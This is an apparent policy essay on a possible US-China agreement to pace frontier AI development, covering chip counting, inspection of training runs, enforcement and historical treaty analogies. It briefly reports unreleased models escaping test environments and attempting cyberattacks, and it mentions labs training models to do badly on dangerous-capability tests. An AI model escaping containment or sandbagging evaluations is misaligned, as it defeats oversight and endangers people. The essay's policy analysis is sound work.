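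On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, or "pace", frontier model development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, and the companies asked government to make the slowdown binding on everyone, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already publicly opposed the idea. The appeal followed several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from sealed test environments inside AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

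Neither government took up the proposal. Stan reported that Beijing called it fearmongering. In November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

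The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that a pacing deal is possible if Washington bargains for it. They had already made the case for cooperation over racing in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025). *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), from October 2026, starts from the premise that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to use the "threat of throttling" to bring about a deal that binds both countries, a bargain they call "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

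Suppose Chinese labs are seven months behind, the average gap that Epoch AI found, and both countries agree to work at half speed. Chinese labs would trail by the same amount of progress for as long as the deal lasted, and would need fourteen months to cover it. If the two countries instead agreed on a ceiling that no lab may pass, American labs would stop when they reached it, and Chinese labs, at their present speed, would catch up seven months later.

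Beijing would prefer the ceiling, which would require Washington to give up its lead. The threat is meant to settle such differences by leaving China worse off without a deal.

Some people in China seem to expect any such bargain to turn out badly. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls reminding a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban crisis to learn to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviet side.

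Compute is the obvious thing to restrict. Rhodium estimates that strict controls would halve China's compute relative to America's in 2027. After that, the threat of controls would weaken if Chinese chip production grew quickly.

The threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington would carry it out. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) describes the H200 decision as a sign that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American policy. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad suggests a greater willingness to risk such disruption, since the Commerce Department issued it days before a summit.

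Beijing also has to believe that Washington would lift the threat afterwards, which looks harder. The United States has already used part of it without asking for any slowdown in return. Beijing has kept its own companies from buying the H200, and Bessent complained of "a paucity of orders". An offer to relax controls is worth less to a government that expects the next administration to tighten them again. It would be worth more to the Chinese labs, which are short of compute, but they won't be in the negotiations.

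The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke objects to mixing safety with trade at all. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), she wrote that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips" and that the talks need protection from the rest of the economic contest. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country, and a throttling threat would confirm that suspicion. Thorbecke would consider the talks a success if each side could see what the other feared and what it was doing about those fears.

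The separation she wants hardly exists, since the treasury secretary leads for the Americans and the September exchange took place during trade talks. However, the new Board of Trade seems to deal with "non-sensitive goods" and leave out advanced chips and AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Her advice fits talks in which the two sides only exchange information. A deal that slows both sides down would need some inducement, and nobody has named a better one than compute.

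### The case against signing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the talks before the May summit but warned against signing anything. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that dialogue tends to drift into binding limits, which hurt the side that complies with them.

Its main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleship tonnage. For about a decade they built the ships the treaty allowed. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without limits, leaving the others with navies organised around rules that Japan no longer recognised.

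The other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In R Street's view, both treaties failed because checking compliance was difficult and violations were easy, and AI is worse on both counts. It says there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain", because counting a model's parameters reveals little about what it can do. A research programme that follows the rules also looks the same as one that breaks them.

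The naval treaty is weak evidence that nobody can verify a limit. A battleship takes years to build, and Japan left openly, with the two years' notice that the treaty required. It left partly because the treaty allowed it only three tons of battleship for every five that Britain or America had, and many Japanese officers resented being fixed in third place. The treaty is better evidence for Goldstein and Salib's premise.

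The Biological Weapons Convention is a worrying precedent because it has no inspection system, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. An AI pledge without inspections would deserve the same suspicion. Model parameters are a poor thing to count, but an agreement could count chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Whether counting chips could work as counting tonnage did in naval treaties depends on what inspectors could observe.

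### Counting chips and finding them

Shipments would be the easiest thing to monitor. Nvidia and AMD know how many processors they sell and to whom, TSMC knows how many it makes, and three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. An inspector could compare their records. The H200 licences already require a comparison of sales to China with US sales, as well as laboratory tests of samples from each shipment.

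The count would miss chips that China makes for itself. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by about 600,000 chips. That many Huawei chips have the computing power of 75,000 to 120,000 of Nvidia's best, enough for a very large training run. For the count to include them, China would have to open Huawei's and SMIC's books, as Japanese companies opened theirs to the Commerce Department in 1986.

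A shipping record also doesn't show where a chip went next. One way to check is to time the chip's reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its closest. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it.

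A fast reply can show that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may just mean a slow network, and silence may mean that somebody has switched the chip off. A skilled thief might extract the key. The check also can't tell who is using the chip, so a Chinese lab could rent a processor in Malaysia that reports its position accurately every hour. And China is unlikely to put an American-designed reporting system into Huawei's processors.

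Smuggling was still a large problem in late 2026. Rhodium writes that the scandal around the Singapore company Megaspeed exposed its scale. Commerce reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau that enforces export controls, and then delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Bessent and others were pressing for it. Commerce listed the company only after the story leaked. Rhodium thinks that any coherent policy, strict or lenient, first requires closing off smuggling and unregulated rental.

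*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, says that documented smuggling profits far exceed the bureau's budget. It recommends that Washington require location checks on controlled chips and chipmaking machines and give people a safe way to report violations. The November 2026 rule instead required licences for five countries where officials suspect diversion. Enforcement under that rule relies on paperwork and on what sellers know about their customers, much as MITI's did when traders began splitting orders to stay under its ¥1 million threshold.

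### Watching data centres and training runs

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling can roughly double that, so 100,000 H200s need around 140 megawatts. A site of that size has its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, which either government can photograph by satellite during construction without the other's permission.

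But a data centre that trains a new model looks the same from above as one that answers customers' questions. A lab could also spread its chips over many small sites. The American rental rule counts linked data centres as one, but that works only if someone knows they are linked.

Electricity meters would help distinguish training from serving customers, because training tends to draw power steadily for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls during the day. However, an operator could disguise a training run by mixing in other work. A power limit would also affect the two countries unequally, because Huawei's chips use about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing. With a limit of 100 megawatts per site, a Chinese lab using Huawei chips would get only as much compute as an American lab using Nvidia chips gets from 40 megawatts.

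The most informative check would be on the training runs themselves. Each lab would declare any run above a set size, record what data and chips it used, and save a copy of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy and see whether they arrived close to the next. If a lab had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, checking 60 of them would catch it about 95 percent of the time, since

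1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

For a run with 1,000 intervals, this would cost about 6 percent of the original compute.

Labs would resist inspections that repeat their training, because an inspector who can do that has everything needed to steal the model. The Japanese chipmakers' cost reports were sensitive, but a rival couldn't have built a DRAM from them. Inspectors would probably have to work inside the lab's building, on machines both governments had examined beforehand.

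This check would only cover runs that a lab had declared. To look for undeclared runs, inspectors could require the lab to account for all its chip-hours. A lab with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its declared training and its customers' use explain 150 million, inspectors can ask about the other 66 million. This method works only if the chip count is right, so hidden factories and smuggled chips would undermine every later check.

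Most of this is technically feasible, but it would take years to set up in full, and no government has agreed to any of it. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, already can't keep up with the pace of AI.

### When a government can't deliver its companies

In 1986 Japan's government made promises about chip prices, but private companies set those prices. China Focus is optimistic that an AI agreement would be easier to enforce. By its count, perhaps two dozen organisations in the US and China hold the most advanced chips and models, and most have close ties to their governments. By comparison, American controls on Chinese goods in 2019 covered some 50,000 exporters. If the two governments wanted outside auditors for large training runs, they could call in each chief executive individually.

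But MITI also knew the chief executives by name, and a handful of companies made nearly all of Japan's memory chips. Brokers still bought the surplus in Tokyo and sold it in Hong Kong. Enforcement depended on how many people could resell the product. In AI, the potential resellers are chip traders, owners of rented data centres, and everyone who can download an open-weight model. The essay partly concedes this, since it expects the chance for an agreement to disappear as Chinese labs sell access to their models abroad and open-weight models spread.

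Washington may have more trouble than Beijing getting its companies to comply with an agreement. The Trump administration has avoided federal AI legislation and pressed the states not to pass their own. When Anthropic insisted on conditions for military use of its Claude models, the Pentagon banned the models, which shows how sharply a leading lab and its government can disagree. Beijing has more control over its companies. It stopped them from buying American chips they wanted, so if a Chinese lab broke an agreement, Washington would reasonably suspect that Beijing had allowed it.

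An AI agreement could copy the part of the 1986 agreement that worked best. Each Japanese company signed its own undertaking with the Commerce Department and reported its own costs, and dumping in the United States stopped within months. Every AI lab above a certain size could similarly sign up to reporting and inspection, and each government could make this a legal condition of running a large data centre. The American lab chiefs who asked for a binding slowdown have at least said they would accept something like this. China's leading labs have signed only a voluntary safety pledge.

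Washington would need to pass its law before it signed. Otherwise it would be promising what its companies might do, as Tokyo did.

### When the words are vague

The clause on third-country markets was conveniently ambiguous, but in less than seven months it became a reason for tariffs. Ambiguity is also a weakness of the 2026 understandings. Bessent has described the Shenzhen agreement in different ways, and China's account doesn't mention the agreement.

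The consequences should be milder than in 1986, when Ronald Reagan declared in advance that any failure would be grounds for action, because nobody has attached a penalty to the Shenzhen understanding. Some vagueness may even help an incident channel, since an official who is unsure whether an accident qualifies should probably call anyway. R Street points out that the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful in crises without limiting either side's weapons.

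Before signing a limit on AI development, the two governments would have to settle whether "training" includes improving a finished model, whether a model that a lab uses only internally counts as released, and which country chips count toward when a Chinese company rents them in Thailand. China Focus proposes three red lines, under which AI may not improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. It adds that American and Chinese technical bodies should jointly define "iteration", "help" and "autonomous". Gilad Abiri suggests in a Caixin opinion article that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Rules of that kind would be narrower than a limit on development and easier to write down.

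In 1991 the United States and Japan found a workable way to measure the foreign share of Japan's chip market. They published two formulas, and the results came out within a percentage point of each other. An AI agreement could start there, with public definitions in both languages and a trial count before any limit took effect, and it should have no side letter.

### When the measure isn't the aim

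Foreign firms got their 20 percent share of the Japanese market, partly because buyers moved orders forward to meet a deadline and partly because Korean companies sold more memory. The Commerce Department stopped dumping in the United States, but no American company came back to DRAMs on its own. In both cases officials could measure what they had agreed on, but it wasn't quite what they wanted.

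A limit on compute would soon run into this problem, because labs keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Three improvements like Moonshot's 25 percent gain in training efficiency would nearly double what a lab could do under a fixed limit, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95. A lab could also copy a better model's outputs instead of doing the training itself. The rule on military decisions has a simpler gap, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds would still count as "involved" in each of them.

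Compute is still a much better proxy for AI capability than market share was for the openness of Japan's market. More compute reliably helps developers build stronger models, whereas foreign firms could hold 20 percent of Japan's market without that market being open.

China Focus proposes that every frontier model undergo an agreed set of dangerous-capability tests before release. The essay argues that companies can't avoid a technical standard by changing how they ship products, as they did with tariffs. But companies can submit a weaker version of a model or train it to do badly on the tests, and tests before release don't cover models that a lab keeps for its own research.

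An agreement would need both a compute limit and tests, some of them unannounced. A technical body should also be able to change the limit every few months without a new negotiation, much as the Commerce Department reset the price floors.

### When outsiders don't take part

The 1986 agreement bound only Japanese companies. Korean firms outside it sold at the higher prices, and the European Community won a ruling against the export controls. An AI deal between the United States and China would cover nearly all of today's frontier AI development, a larger share of its field than the price floors covered. But outsiders could catch up sooner. Samsung took nine years to go from its first DRAM to leading the market. A lab in a third country that downloaded the best open-weight model of December 2026 would start about three months behind the frontier, and it could pass the leaders within a year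 if they had stopped advancing.

Such a lab would need a great deal of compute. It would be in a weaker position than Samsung was in the 1980s, when Korean chipmakers could buy machines and licences from several countries. Anybody who wants to train a frontier model today needs processors from TSMC or SMIC and memory from one of a few companies. These suppliers could enforce a deal on the rest of the world by refusing very large orders from labs that had not accepted inspections.

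The Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese governments would have to be parties to the agreement, or at least help write it. Hong Kong and Singapore paid more for chips because of the 1986 agreement, which they had no part in, and Europe filed a trade complaint. Washington and Beijing could expect the same reaction if they told other countries' companies whom to supply. Suppliers would want compensation for lost orders, and countries without labs would want assured access to the models. Publishing a frontier model's weights would also have to count as a release under the agreement. That would be hardest for China to accept, because its labs have built their position on open weights.

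### When the other side can hit back

The 1987 tariffs worked on Japan because Japan had little choice but to accept them. China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting rare earths. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, it has also reduced its dependence on the American market and built up its own regulatory weapons.

China Focus cites the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic pressure to work. The country applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have nowhere else to buy, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. American pressure over chips partly meets the first two while Huawei remains well behind. Asking China to stay second forever fails the third. A mutual, temporary limit might meet it, which is another reason to think Goldstein and Salib's threat could work only for a deal that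 binds both sides.

An agreement can also be enforced without sanctions, because if one side broke a limit, the other could stop observing it. This remedy needs no special leverage, and members of the naval treaty had roughly the same one. How well it works depends on how fast inspectors notice a violation. Suppose AI tools let a lab work at three times today's speed, and it cheats while the others stand still. If inspectors take three months to notice, the lab gains nine months of progress at today's speed. With monthly inspections, it gains three months of progress.

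The response to a violation should also be proportionate, because both sides wanted to avoid a full return to racing. If one country's labs exceeded a compute limit by 10 percent, the other country's labs might be allowed 10 percent more until the first had made up for the excess. In 1986 Washington judged on its own whether Japan had complied, and both sides resented the result. Under an AI agreement, a joint commission would have to decide whether a country had complied, and the incident channel could send it the first reports.

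Racing again as a penalty would also increase the danger to both countries if that danger is people losing control of a powerful AI system. Withholding chips, machines or minerals would slow the cheating country without speeding up the other. Such penalties are expensive when both countries can retaliate, and Washington has found them hard to sustain. In 1987 only one side could punish the other, but an agreement that limited both American and Chinese labs would need penalties that China could use too, such as withholding rare earths.
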